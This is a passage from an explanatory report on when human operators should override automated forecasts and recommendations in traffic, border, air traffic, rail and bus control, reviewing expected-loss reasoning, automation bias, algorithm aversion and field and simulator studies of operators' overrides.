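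Old data are harder to spot because the numbers look plausible. If 2,090 vehicles an hour are arriving on the exit road described earlier, ten-minute-old data leave out about 48 waiting vehicles, and the road has room for only 57. The operator therefore needs to see when the detectors last sent a measurement, which may be long before the screen last refreshed.

The operator also needs an alternative that doesn't rely on the same data. Someone who picks a manual plan using the broken detector's count will repeat the software's mistake.

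### When the forecast is probably wrong

Sometimes the system works as designed but has no data on something the operator knows about, such as a crash that a driver has just reported. The operator then has to confirm that the event is real, that the forecast doesn't already account for it, and that it is large enough to change the decision.

Suppose the software predicts 1,900 vehicles an hour on the exit road, where the lights can pass 1,800, and the operator hears that a closure upstream will turn 300 of them away. If the software has no record of the closure, 1,600 is a better estimate. But if a colleague entered the closure ten minutes ago, the forecast already includes it, and an operator who subtracts another 300 will give the exit road too little green time. A closure that turns away only 50 vehicles doesn't change the decision, because the remaining 1,850 an hour are still more than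 the lights can pass and the exit road still needs extra green.

### When the forecast is right but the goal is wrong

An operator can accept a forecast and still reject the action recommended in response. FHWA's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* describes software that recommends a response plan for a whole road corridor and sends it to the network operators to review and approve. The operators may agree that congestion is coming but object to where the plan would send the traffic.

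A person can have good reason to overrule software's recommendation even when the forecast behind it is perfect. *Multi-Horizon Explainable Queue Forecasting and Resource-Aware Decision Support for Intelligent Border Control* (Mama, Christidi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that forecasts queues at border crossings and recommends how to allocate lanes. For each queue, its objective multiplies the predicted waiting time by the predicted number of vehicles and by a priority weight. If all the weights are equal, ten buses facing a 30-minute wait score 300 and 40 cars facing a 20-minute wait score 800. The cars then count for more than twice as much, although the buses might hold 500 people and the cars 80.

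Here the operator needs evidence about values and authority: what the software is set to minimise, who would gain or lose from the action, and which policy gives someone else priority. A personal preference for buses isn't enough. If the same objection comes up every week, the authority should change the weights so that staff don't have to keep overriding the system.

### Comparing the expected losses

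The operator should override the system when the expected loss from the operator's alternative is lower than the expected loss from the system's action. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A good reason to doubt the forecast isn't enough to justify an override, because the operator's alternative may be worse.

Let q be the probability that the system's action is wrong, given everything the operator knows. Let S be what the operator's alternative would save if the action is wrong, which is nothing if the alternative fails too, and C what it would cost if the action is right. Overriding is better when:

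q × S > (1 − q) × C

Suppose the system forecasts light traffic on the exit road and recommends a shorter green. The operator has just heard that a football match is going into extra time. If the forecast is right, keeping the longer green adds 60 vehicle-minutes of needless waiting on the cross street. If it is wrong, the longer green keeps the queue off the motorway, which the road authority values at 540 vehicle-minutes. Overriding is better whenever q, the probability that the forecast is wrong, is above 60 ÷ (60 + 540), or 10%.

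An operator who thinks the forecast has an 80% chance of being right should therefore still override it. On four out of five such days, the longer green will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who judges operators only by whether the forecast came true will discourage overrides that were sensible when the operators made them.

### Why most overrides can be mistaken

The same reasoning applies to a whole control room over a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the system's output is wrong in 2% of cases, and operators catch 70% of the errors but also reject 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 are wrong and operators catch 14 of them. The other six are missed overrides, where the operator let a wrong output stand. Of the 980 correct outputs, operators reject 49.

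Operators thus make 63 overrides, of which 14 (about 22%) are correct and 49 are mistaken. They catch most of the errors, but most of their overrides are still mistaken because sound outputs far outnumber faulty ones. Allowing overrides therefore reduces total harm only if catching an error prevents, on average, more than 3.5 times the harm that a mistaken override causes (49 ÷ 14). The six missed errors don't affect this comparison because they would do the same harm if operators couldn't override.

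The answer depends heavily on how often the system is wrong:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Correct overrides, % of all cases | Mistaken overrides, % of all cases | Share of overrides that are correct | How many times the cost of a mistaken override a caught error must save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35 | 4.98 | 7% | 14.2 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 4.9 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 4.75 | 42% | 1.4 |
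| 10% | 7 | 4.5 | 61% | 0.6 |

As the software improves, overrides become less worthwhile unless operators also become more selective. In the 2% case, if operators rejected only 1% of sound outputs instead of 5%, a caught error would have to prevent only 0.7 times the loss caused by a mistaken override for overriding to be worthwhile. If they caught every error but still rejected 5% of sound outputs, the figure would fall only to 2.45. Training that merely makes operators more suspicious could therefore do harm.

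Overrides can be useful even when few of them are correct. If a mistaken override causes a few minutes of delay and a correct one prevents a collision, the harm prevented may be thousands of times greater than the harm from the delay. How often real operators catch errors and reject sound advice is a question for the human performance studies.

### What the interface can supply

A display can help operators reject fewer correct forecasts by showing when a forecast is more likely to be wrong. One way is to show an alert for unfamiliar conditions, which the software detects by comparing current data with the model's training data. Suppose the alert appears in 10% of cases, and forecasts are wrong in 11% of those cases but only 1% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 2%. If operators catch 70% of wrong forecasts and reject 5% of correct ones, with or without an alert, about 63% of their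 overrides are correct when the alert is on and about 12% when it is off. Operators would therefore do better to reserve most of their checking for cases with an alert.

Such an alert means only that the model was trained on little data from similar conditions. The forecast may still be right, and the operator may have just as little experience of a flood or a power failure.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. It is most useful when the operator compares it with the threshold for changing the decision. Suppose a border supervisor opens another lane if the wait will exceed 60 minutes, and the forecast is 40. If the interval is 30 to 50 minutes, uncertainty in the forecast gives the supervisor little reason to act, but if it is 15 to 90, the supervisor might at least call in another officer.

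These ranges and probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To check this, an operator of the system can collect 200 such forecasts and count how often the event happened. If it happened in only 120 cases, a displayed 80% means about 60%, and anyone who uses the displayed figure in the expected-loss rule will trust the system too much. Difficult conditions should be checked separately, since the freeway models that Wang's team tested gave ranges far too narrow when traffic was entering or leaving congestion.

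Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If pilots abandon three landings in 1,000 and climb away, software that gives every landing a 0.3% chance of this is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a controller tell which landings are more likely to be abandoned.

Explaining a forecast helps operators check whether it includes what they know. For example, a list of the closures the model has taken into account would prevent the double counting described above. But a plausible explanation can also make a wrong forecast more persuasive and so add to automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation without checking it enough.

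### Ranges and reasons at a border crossing

The design by Mama and colleagues includes several of these features. It forecasts waiting times and queue lengths 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead, using models made of many small decision trees. Two more models estimate the lower and upper ends of a 95% range for the waiting time. The true wait should fall below this range 2.5% of the time and above it 2.5% of the time. The software gives staff the forecast, the range, an explanation and any recommendation, and marks which actions need a person's approval.

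The researchers want explanations in everyday terms, for instance that lorries are waiting longer because one lane is partly out of service and they are arriving faster than customs can process them. An officer who knows that the lane reopened five minutes ago then has a specific reason to doubt the forecast. The software also records where it has used an estimate in place of a real measurement, which would help staff recognise when the data has failed.

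The models were trained on 28 days of artificial data and tested on the following seven. The average error in predicted waiting time was 5.0 minutes for forecasts made 15 minutes ahead and 8.5 minutes for those made two hours ahead. As in the freeway and railway studies, a minority of cases had much larger errors.

Mama and colleagues haven't reported how often the true wait fell within the 95% ranges, so readers can't tell whether the ranges are calibrated. They also ran no trial with border staff. The study shows how to build a display with these ranges but provides no evidence that officers make better decisions with one.

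### Warning tower controllers of aborted landings

SafeOPS, an EU-funded project that finished at the end of 2022, asked controllers what they wanted from a forecast of go-arounds, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. A go-around is a normal manoeuvre, but it can bring the aircraft close to one that has just taken off from the same runway. The crew attend to flying the aircraft before they radio the controller, who may not hear of the go-around until tens of seconds after it starts.

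The project's software used flight-tracking signals and weather reports to predict go-arounds before they happened. Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, give its results for Munich, where 646 of 227,044 approaches ended in a go-around:

| Distance from the runway when the software makes its prediction | Share of go-arounds it predicted | Share of its alerts that were correct |
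|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 8% | 91% |
| 4 nautical miles | 21% | 87% |
| 2 nautical miles | 34% | 88% |

At four nautical miles, the software would correctly predict about six go-arounds in 10,000 approaches, miss 22 or 23, and raise one false alarm. It would be right about more than 99.7% of approaches, as would a rule that always predicts a landing. An alert is strong evidence of a go-around, but the absence of an alert only lowers the chance of one from 2.8 in 1,000, the rate for all approaches, to about 2.3 in 1,000.

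The designers could have caught more go-arounds by accepting more false alarms. But go-arounds are so rare that false alarms on just 1% of landings, or about 100 in 10,000 approaches, would outnumber real go-arounds several times over. The earlier study *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) had the same problem, because its alert would have had to be on much of the time to catch most go-arounds.

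SafeOPS interviewed nine tower controllers for four hours each. Six concluded that they would rather see only a warning when the probability passed a threshold, typically 90% or higher, than the probability itself. Some found the percentage hard to interpret, and four worried that a number next to the aircraft's call sign might look like part of it. Seven wanted the reasons for a prediction shown only on request. All nine wanted warnings as early as possible, and none wanted the software to act by itself. Seven said how often they used the tool would depend on its reliability.

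The nine controllers were relaxed about go-arounds that the tool failed to predict, since every go-around already comes as a surprise. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, from the EU's research news service, likewise reports that controllers would accept missed go-arounds if the predicted ones carried 90% confidence. But the nine had seen the tool only in animations, and their views might change after a month of real use, whether or not it issued any alerts.

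Controllers would also find it hard to judge the tool's reliability from their own experience. At the four-mile accuracy, it would have produced about 155 alerts on the Munich approaches in nearly two years, fewer than two a week for the whole airport. Someone has to collect the results centrally and tell the controllers how often the alerts are right.

### What controllers did with the alerts

Five controllers then took part in a simple simulation of poor visibility, with one aircraft landing and another waiting to take off. Beller and colleagues decided in advance which alerts would be correct. Controllers are supposed to keep the two aircraft at least three nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically. Without an alert, a go-around brought them within 1.93 nautical miles horizontally while they were less than 300 metres apart vertically.

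With a correct alert at four miles, the controller held the departing aircraft on the runway, told the arriving one to go around, and released the departure once the other had turned away. The aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically, and the controller had to make only one instruction or call after both were airborne, down from three. A correct alert at six miles also kept them well apart, but the departing aircraft lost its slot. At two miles the alert made no difference, because the controller had already cleared the departure for take-off.

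When the tool gave a false alarm at four miles, the controller again held the departing aircraft on the runway. This left no room for the arriving aircraft to land, so the controller had to order a go-around that would not otherwise have happened. The aircraft stayed safely apart, but the go-around wasted time and added work. It would also distort the tool's record, because anyone checking the alerts against what happened next would find an alert followed by a go-around and count the false alarm as a success.

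In *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report*, Beller, Abate and colleagues (2023) estimate that for every 10,000 approaches, the tool would make about seven go-arounds safer and reduce capacity in about three cases. They also describe dangers that they consider highly unlikely. A controller might become too sure that an aircraft will land or go around, or might cancel a take-off so late that the departing aircraft runs off the runway.

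By the expected-loss rule, if a needless response to a false alarm does as much harm as a correct alert prevents, acting on alerts is worthwhile once more than half of them are correct. A 90% threshold would make sense by this rule if a false alarm did nine times as much harm as a correct alert prevented. Yet the controllers said that a false alarm would reduce capacity but not safety, so their preference for 90% probably has more to do with distraction and trust. Beller and colleagues leave the minimum accuracy to a future cost-benefit study.

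The simulation covered one runway layout with fixed aircraft weights and speeds, and didn't test how controllers respond to alerts under a normal workload. *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) later presented a method for estimating how often the new procedures would leave aircraft too close together.

### When to ask for human input

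Nobody can check every output, so designers must decide when a system should ask a person for help. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this should depend on how much a human judgement would improve the decision, rather than on whether the system expects the person to disagree. Even a large disagreement may be entirely predictable, in which case asking the person may add no new information.

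Suppose the software's delay forecast for one junction is always ten minutes lower than the operator's estimate. Designers can correct this large disagreement by adding ten minutes to the forecast, so the operator doesn't need to override it. At another junction, the software predicts a five-minute delay every day, while the operator estimates two minutes on some days and eight on others. They differ by only three minutes, but the operator knows something that the software can't infer.

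Under a simplified linear model, Tan and colleagues derive the value of asking about a single factor as:

value of asking = (effect on the outcome)² × variation in human judgement that the AI cannot predict

If either part is near zero, the question isn't worth asking. The effect here means the effect of the part of a person's judgement that the AI can't predict. A factor can therefore matter a great deal and still not need a person, if the AI can already predict what people think of it.

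The researchers tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Language models rated ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers added human judgements on a few aspects to predict the reviewers' average score. With human judgements on three aspects chosen by their rule, they came within 0.013 points of the accuracy they got from human judgements on all ten. With two aspects, choosing those where they expected the most disagreement made the average error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than using their rule. That difference is substantial, since for one of the models the gap between using only AI ratings and using all the human judgements was about 0.2 points.

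The experiment did not involve traffic, and its figures may be optimistic because another language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews. Still, the reasoning about predictable disagreement applies to any forecast with a consistent bias. The best three aspects were the same for every paper, and a fixed list did as well as the calculated rule. A control room might get most of the benefit from a short standard list of questions, such as whether any road has closed in the past ten minutes, but this would need testing.

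The rule can also miss important factors that rarely come up. It never selected ethics as an aspect to ask about, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that people always assess certain factors, including safety, whatever the result of the calculation. For a traffic diversion, one such factor would be hospital access, which an operator should check every time even though it will rarely change the decision.

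## What studies show about people using overrides

An operator who is required to check hospital access before every diversion may still approve one without checking, because the last fifty were fine and two other alerts are waiting. Another operator may reject a good diversion because the software made a bad mistake last week. Whether an override makes transport safer depends on how often operators make each of these mistakes.

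### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias, or checking automated advice too little, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the software raised no alert. For example, a tower controller might assume that an aircraft will land because the go-around tool has given no alert. Complacency, a closely related problem, means monitoring the system too rarely because it has nearly always worked.

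Some people use software too little, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

Automation bias and complacency lead staff to accept bad recommendations, while algorithm aversion leads them to override good ones. A manager who keeps warning staff about the software's failures may therefore reduce missed overrides but increase mistaken ones. The number of overrides doesn't show which problem a control room has. Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each rejects 20. One may have caught every error, while the other may have rejected 20 good recommendations and carried out all the bad ones.

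### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to any control room where people supervise software.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine, and leave the operator to monitor the system and handle the rest.

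Operators lose skill at tasks they seldom do. Their knowledge declines as well as their manual technique. Someone who no longer sets signal timings, for example, gets less feedback on how a particular junction responds to them.

Operators who only monitor also lose awareness of the current situation. An operator who controls traffic by hand knows what has just happened and what is likely to happen next, but one who has only been watching has to work this out after the alarm sounds. Bainbridge added that people can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

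Finally, the system hands over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the cases that reach the operator are harder than average and often urgent. On the motorway exit road described earlier, an operator who last chose a timing plan a year ago might have 12 minutes to find out why the forecast is wrong, pick a better plan and get it running before the queue reaches the motorway.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

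*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study of people taking over from failed automation, describes a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. The meta-analysis found that when more of a task was automated, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over. The effect was stronger when the automation recommended or carried out actions than when it only gathered and analysed information.

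Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

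The usual reply to Bainbridge is that her conclusion depends on how an organisation designs the job. Designers can leave some routine decisions to people, and managers can schedule practice and keep enough staff on duty for a sudden takeover. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that designers concentrate on reliable automation that gathers and presents information and helps controllers decide. These measures cost money, and the spending is harder to justify as failures become rarer.

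### Controllers with an imperfect aid

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. The controllers used it in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes and controllers mostly monitor them. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and reported less mental workload than without it. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

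Another simulator study, *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, seems to point the other way. It tested an aid that suggested how to resolve conflicts between aircraft, with 24 participants split between medium and heavy traffic. Participants did better with the aid than without it, even when it was sometimes wrong, and were just as aware of the situation. Its errors lowered their trust in it, but they relied on it as much as before.

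The two results are compatible, because an aid can improve average performance and still make people worse at catching its errors. Suppose a controller working alone would detect 18 of 20 conflicts. An aid flags 19 of them, and the controller deals with all 19 but has only a 50% chance of noticing the one it missed. The controller now detects 19.5 conflicts on average, but the chance of detecting the one the aid missed has fallen from 90% to 50%. An evaluator who looks only at the average will miss this drop, which occurs when the controller needs to overrule the aid.

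### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether air traffic controllers would accept software that solved problems exactly as they did. No such software existed, so he and his colleagues simulated it. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them still finishing their training, first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. About two weeks later, they saw the same conflicts rotated on the screen, with the entry and exit points renamed. Each came with a solution supposedly from an automated adviser. Half of these solutions were recordings of the controller's own earlier solution, and half were a colleague's different but safe one. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each.

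The participants accepted 337 of the 512 suggestions, or 66%. They accepted 57% of their colleagues' solutions and 75% of their own, rejecting their own earlier solutions 64 times out of 256. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

The controllers may have rejected the advice because their preferences had changed, rather than because they disliked machines. In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn showed 14 Swedish controllers the same conflict four times. Ten of them solved it the same way every time by at least one measure, such as whether they steered an aircraft behind the other or in front of it. They were less consistent in the details, such as which aircraft to turn and in which direction. A controller who turned an aircraft left last month may prefer to turn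 it right today, regardless of whether a person or a machine suggests turning left.

The follow-up also tested whether the supposed source of a suggestion mattered. Five experienced controllers were told that some suggestions came from a person and others from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the test could hardly have shown a difference in acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" suggestions as slightly safer. Two controllers said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. In a separate test, nine trainees accepted 26 of 36 suggestions.

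These studies show that an operator's response is a poor guide to whether the software was right. Every suggestion in the Shannon experiment would have resolved the conflict, so none of the 175 rejections corrected an error. The rejections were not necessarily harmful either, because the controller could choose another safe solution. The researchers had told controllers that the suggestions would always work but might not be the best, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. These instructions probably led to more rejections.

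Controllers accepted 75% of suggestions in complex traffic and 57% in simpler traffic. Westin thinks time pressure may have kept them from fully evaluating the advice. Busy controllers may also have more to gain from help, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Half of the suggestions appeared under management by consent and half under management by exception, and Westin found no difference in how controllers responded. The two arrangements differed only when the 15-second limit ran out, which seldom happened because controllers usually answered within about six seconds. We can therefore infer little from this result about a control room where an operator is too busy to answer.

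### Signallers using automatic route setting

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers worked in their usual training simulator at three levels of automation. They used automatic route setting at the highest level and set every route themselves at the lowest. At the middle level, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller changed them. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

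Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9. The simulator scored each whole session against the timetable.

| Level of automation | Average workload before the closure | Average workload after it | Score for the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic route setting | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Fixed paths | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Manual | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

Automatic route setting gave the highest average score and the least variation between signallers. It also had the steepest rise in workload when the platform closed, because signallers who had mostly been watching had to start routing trains around the blockage. Bainbridge's argument predicts such a rise. Even after the closure, signallers using automatic route setting rated their workload lower than when they routed every train by hand on an undisrupted railway.

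The signallers also steered the software with reminders, which are electronic safety markers that block routes over a section of track, for example to protect a closed platform. With automatic route setting, signallers spent several times longer placing reminders than at the other two levels, because a reminder also stops the software from choosing a route they don't want. A count of overrides in a signal box would have to include these markers as well as the times signallers switched the software off.

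Six signallers are too few for firm conclusions. Balfe and colleagues could not measure performance separately after the closure or find out how often the software's choices were wrong. Fifteen quiet minutes also can't show how a signaller's skills change over several years.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding is key*, watched experienced signallers at work for 90 minutes each in four signalling centres. The signallers behaved quite differently even when their workstation conditions were very similar. Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable the automation is, but in this study it depended most on how well signallers understood the automation. A signaller who knows why the software holds a train can better judge whether the reason still applies. But the study measured signallers' trust in the software, which does not show whether they judged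 it correctly.

### Holding buses in Chicago

Most of this research took place in simulators, but *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes a test on a real bus service in Chicago. The software recommended when to hold buses so that they ran at even intervals.

Uneven gaps make passengers wait longer even when the number of buses stays the same, because more people arrive during the long gaps. The average wait is:

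average wait = (average gap ÷ 2) × (1 + (standard deviation of gaps ÷ average gap)²)

If buses come exactly every 8 minutes, passengers wait 4 minutes on average. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 14 minutes, the average gap is still 8 minutes, but the standard deviation is 6 minutes and the average wait rises to 6.25 minutes. A simple remedy is to hold a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap in front. A bus 2 minutes behind the one ahead and 14 minutes in front of the next would be held for 6 minutes, making both gaps 8 minutes.

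The Chicago software used this rule as a backup. Its main recommendations came from a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulation of the route. The network used the gaps between buses, the bus's position on the route, and estimates of how many people were on board and waiting. Separate limits stopped it from recommending very long holds or making buses too late. The researchers expected some drivers to hold for only part of the recommended time, so they included this behavior in the training.

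Supervisors received the recommendations in a phone app and had to pass them on to drivers. For five days in October 2022, a supervisor at one terminal of route 81 used the app and told drivers when to leave. Staff shortages caused 15 to 25% of trips on the route to be cancelled, and garage clerks entered the cancellations in the app so the software could allow for them. For two weeks in November 2023, two supervisors on route 66 met buses at stops along the way and asked drivers to wait.

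Many drivers did not follow the supervisors' instructions. On route 81, the researchers counted an instruction as followed if the bus left within 45 seconds of the time the supervisor had given. Drivers followed 28 of 80 instructions (35%). On route 66, they followed 99 of 174 (57%). Rodriguez and colleagues think drivers complied more on route 66 because a supervisor was standing at the stop.

The route 66 figure is less certain because the researchers had to infer compliance from how long each bus stood at the stop. They counted a driver as complying if the bus stayed longer than expected by a margin that only 10% of other buses exceeded. So even if every driver had ignored the supervisors, the researchers would probably have counted about 17 of the 174 drivers as complying.

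Drivers likely refused instructions for several reasons. On route 81, they complied less often when the instruction was further from the timetable, and those who didn't comply tended to leave closer to the scheduled time. The Chicago Transit Authority had told drivers that it would not enforce punctuality during the trial, but some may have found it hard to break the habit of keeping to the timetable. Some believed that leaving late would cut into their break at the other end of the route. On route 66, some stops were just before traffic lights, so a driver who waited might miss the green light.

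Drivers who didn't comply also tended to be more senior. These drivers may have known something useful about the route or been overconfident. Rodriguez and colleagues also warn that the buses needing instructions may have been more likely to have junior drivers. The study did not assess whether each refusal made the service better or worse, so the number of mistaken refusals is unknown.

Passengers still waited less during both trials than in the two weeks before:

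| Route and time of day | Average wait before | Average wait in the trial | Change in wait | Change in trips run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 81, morning | 7.25 minutes | 6.62 minutes | −8.7% | +2.4% |
| Route 81, afternoon | 8.28 minutes | 6.63 minutes | −19.9% | +6.2% |
| Route 66, afternoon | 5.13 minutes | 4.83 minutes | −5.8% | −3.7% |

Extra buses explain only part of the largest improvement, the shorter afternoon wait on route 81. If the gaps between buses had stayed as uneven as before, 6.2% more trips would have cut the wait to about 7.8 minutes, so roughly 70% of the reduction came from something else. Crowding on that route also fell, with the load exceeded by only one afternoon bus in ten dropping from 65 passengers to 55. On route 66, waits improved at stops after the holding points but not at stops before them, which suggests that holding buses helped.

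The trials can't show how much of the benefit came from the software. The transit authority assigned extra supervisors, and the usual afternoon supervisor on route 81 had been less effective than the morning one. More attention from supervisors using the simple rule might have achieved much of the same benefit. The trials also had no comparison route and lasted three weeks in total.

An earlier simulation by William Phillips and colleagues helps explain how passengers could benefit despite so many refusals. When every bus was equally likely to comply, 50% compliance gave 88% of the greatest possible benefit. The benefit dropped substantially when certain buses never complied. A transit authority therefore needs to know which drivers refuse as well as how often. If a few drivers account for most refusals, talking to them may help more than changing the software.

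The supervisors also used the app in a way its designers had not planned. When it showed a bus running very late towards the terminal, they sometimes turned the bus round a few stops early so it could start its next trip on time. They did this only eight times, too few to measure the effect, but most of the buses ended up well spaced. The forecasts were useful here even though the software had not recommended turning the buses early.

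### Why reliable software can still give poor joint results

Early research on automation bias was mostly about people who followed bad advice. Tobias Rieger, Linda Onnasch, Eileen Roesler and Dietrich Manzey addressed the opposite problem, people rejecting good advice, in a 2025 paper on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains that people with a very accurate aid often do better than they would without it but worse than the aid would alone. They catch some of its errors but reject even more of its correct answers.

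In-Mind suggests three reasons why people override software. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something and feel uneasy about approving everything. They underestimate the software's accuracy even after seeing the figures, and they tend to trust advice more when they think it comes from a person.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In every 100 decisions, people changed the AI's answer from right to wrong four more times than from wrong to right.

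*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better performer, but did better than either alone when the person was. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect of combining them, in either direction.

A traffic model trained on years of ordinary mornings may forecast them better than any operator could, but during an unreported crash, an operator with a camera may have information that the model lacks. Operators will therefore probably make things worse if they adjust routine forecasts, but help if they step in after such a crash.

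People also differ in how much they gain from automated advice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a face-matching experiment in which the average participant improved with the software's help but remained less accurate than the software. Nearly half of participants matched or beat it. Those who trusted the software improved more, but they also seemed more likely to accept its errors.

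Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of an operator's value because it counts every error equally. Under the expected-loss rule, preventing one collision can justify many needless delays. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to achieve better results than either could alone. An operator who never improves the system's forecasts may still be essential when the system fails.

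Reliable software also gives people less reason to check it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive as failures become rarer. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the operator values at $1, and the employer pays a bonus only for catching an error. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $50 if one output in 50 is wrong, and at least $1,000 if one in 1,000 is. Large bonuses would also tempt operators to report errors that weren't there.

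### How well the remedies work

Some direct experimental evidence supports showing trainees the software's failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people running a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare failures of the decision aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but were still at some risk of following wrong advice. Training for traffic staff should also include plenty of correct recommendations that look odd, since trainees who see only failures may learn to reject too many recommendations.

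A short briefing is unlikely to be enough for safe use. Researchers at Ohio State University concluded that good AI and brief training do not guarantee it (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). They recommend testing people and software together, with good, mediocre and poor software output.

The evidence for manual practice is less direct. The pilots in Casner's study kept most of their hand-flying skill but struggled with the thinking that automation usually did for them. This suggests that traffic managers should practise estimating demand and choosing a plan without the forecast, as well as entering commands by hand. However, the study didn't test whether such practice would have prevented the decline, and it involved pilots rather than traffic managers.

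Another remedy is to ask for the operator's judgement before showing the software's. Zhang argues in a doctoral thesis from Munich that people struggle to work with a recommendation they had no part in forming, especially when it is wrong. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own answer first. In an online experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Asking for the operator's judgement first also takes time, so it might suit a traffic manager planning departures for the next hour but not a controller with seconds to separate two aircraft. It may also make people defend their first answer against better advice, which would increase mistaken overrides.

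In the experiment described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who could see the reasoning behind the software's advice used it more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Telling them how confident the software was had no net benefit. When its confidence was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Most studies of this kind have used aids that only diagnose a situation, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of advice on avoiding ship collisions. Traffic systems often recommend an action as well, so the older results may not fully apply to them.

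Limiting operators' workload makes sense, but the evidence for it is indirect. Controllers at Shannon accepted more advice in complex traffic, perhaps without checking it fully. When a platform closed, the London signallers' workload roughly doubled if they were using automatic route setting, and rose by less at the other two levels of automation. Neither experiment tested a limit. A manager can still work out when operators will run out of time to check recommendations properly. If 60 recommendations arrive in an hour and each takes 45 seconds to check, checking takes 45 minutes and leaves the operator 15 for everything else, including responding to a crash that has made the forecasts unreliable. The control room would then need a second person, fewer recommendations, or a rule about which ones can go ahead unchecked.

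## What a safety case for an override must show

Before anything goes wrong, whoever runs a control room should be able to justify adding a second operator or letting some recommendations go ahead unchecked. Safety assurance is the work of gathering and testing evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers usually present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

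The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) defines safety as a state in which the risk of harm to people or property is acceptable. By that standard, an override can sometimes fail, but someone has to decide how often it must work and show that it does. The evidence must also match the conditions in which the override will be used. For example, evidence from an operator watching two junctions by day doesn't show that the override will work for an operator watching forty at night.

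For an override of a traffic forecast, the argument needs five claims:

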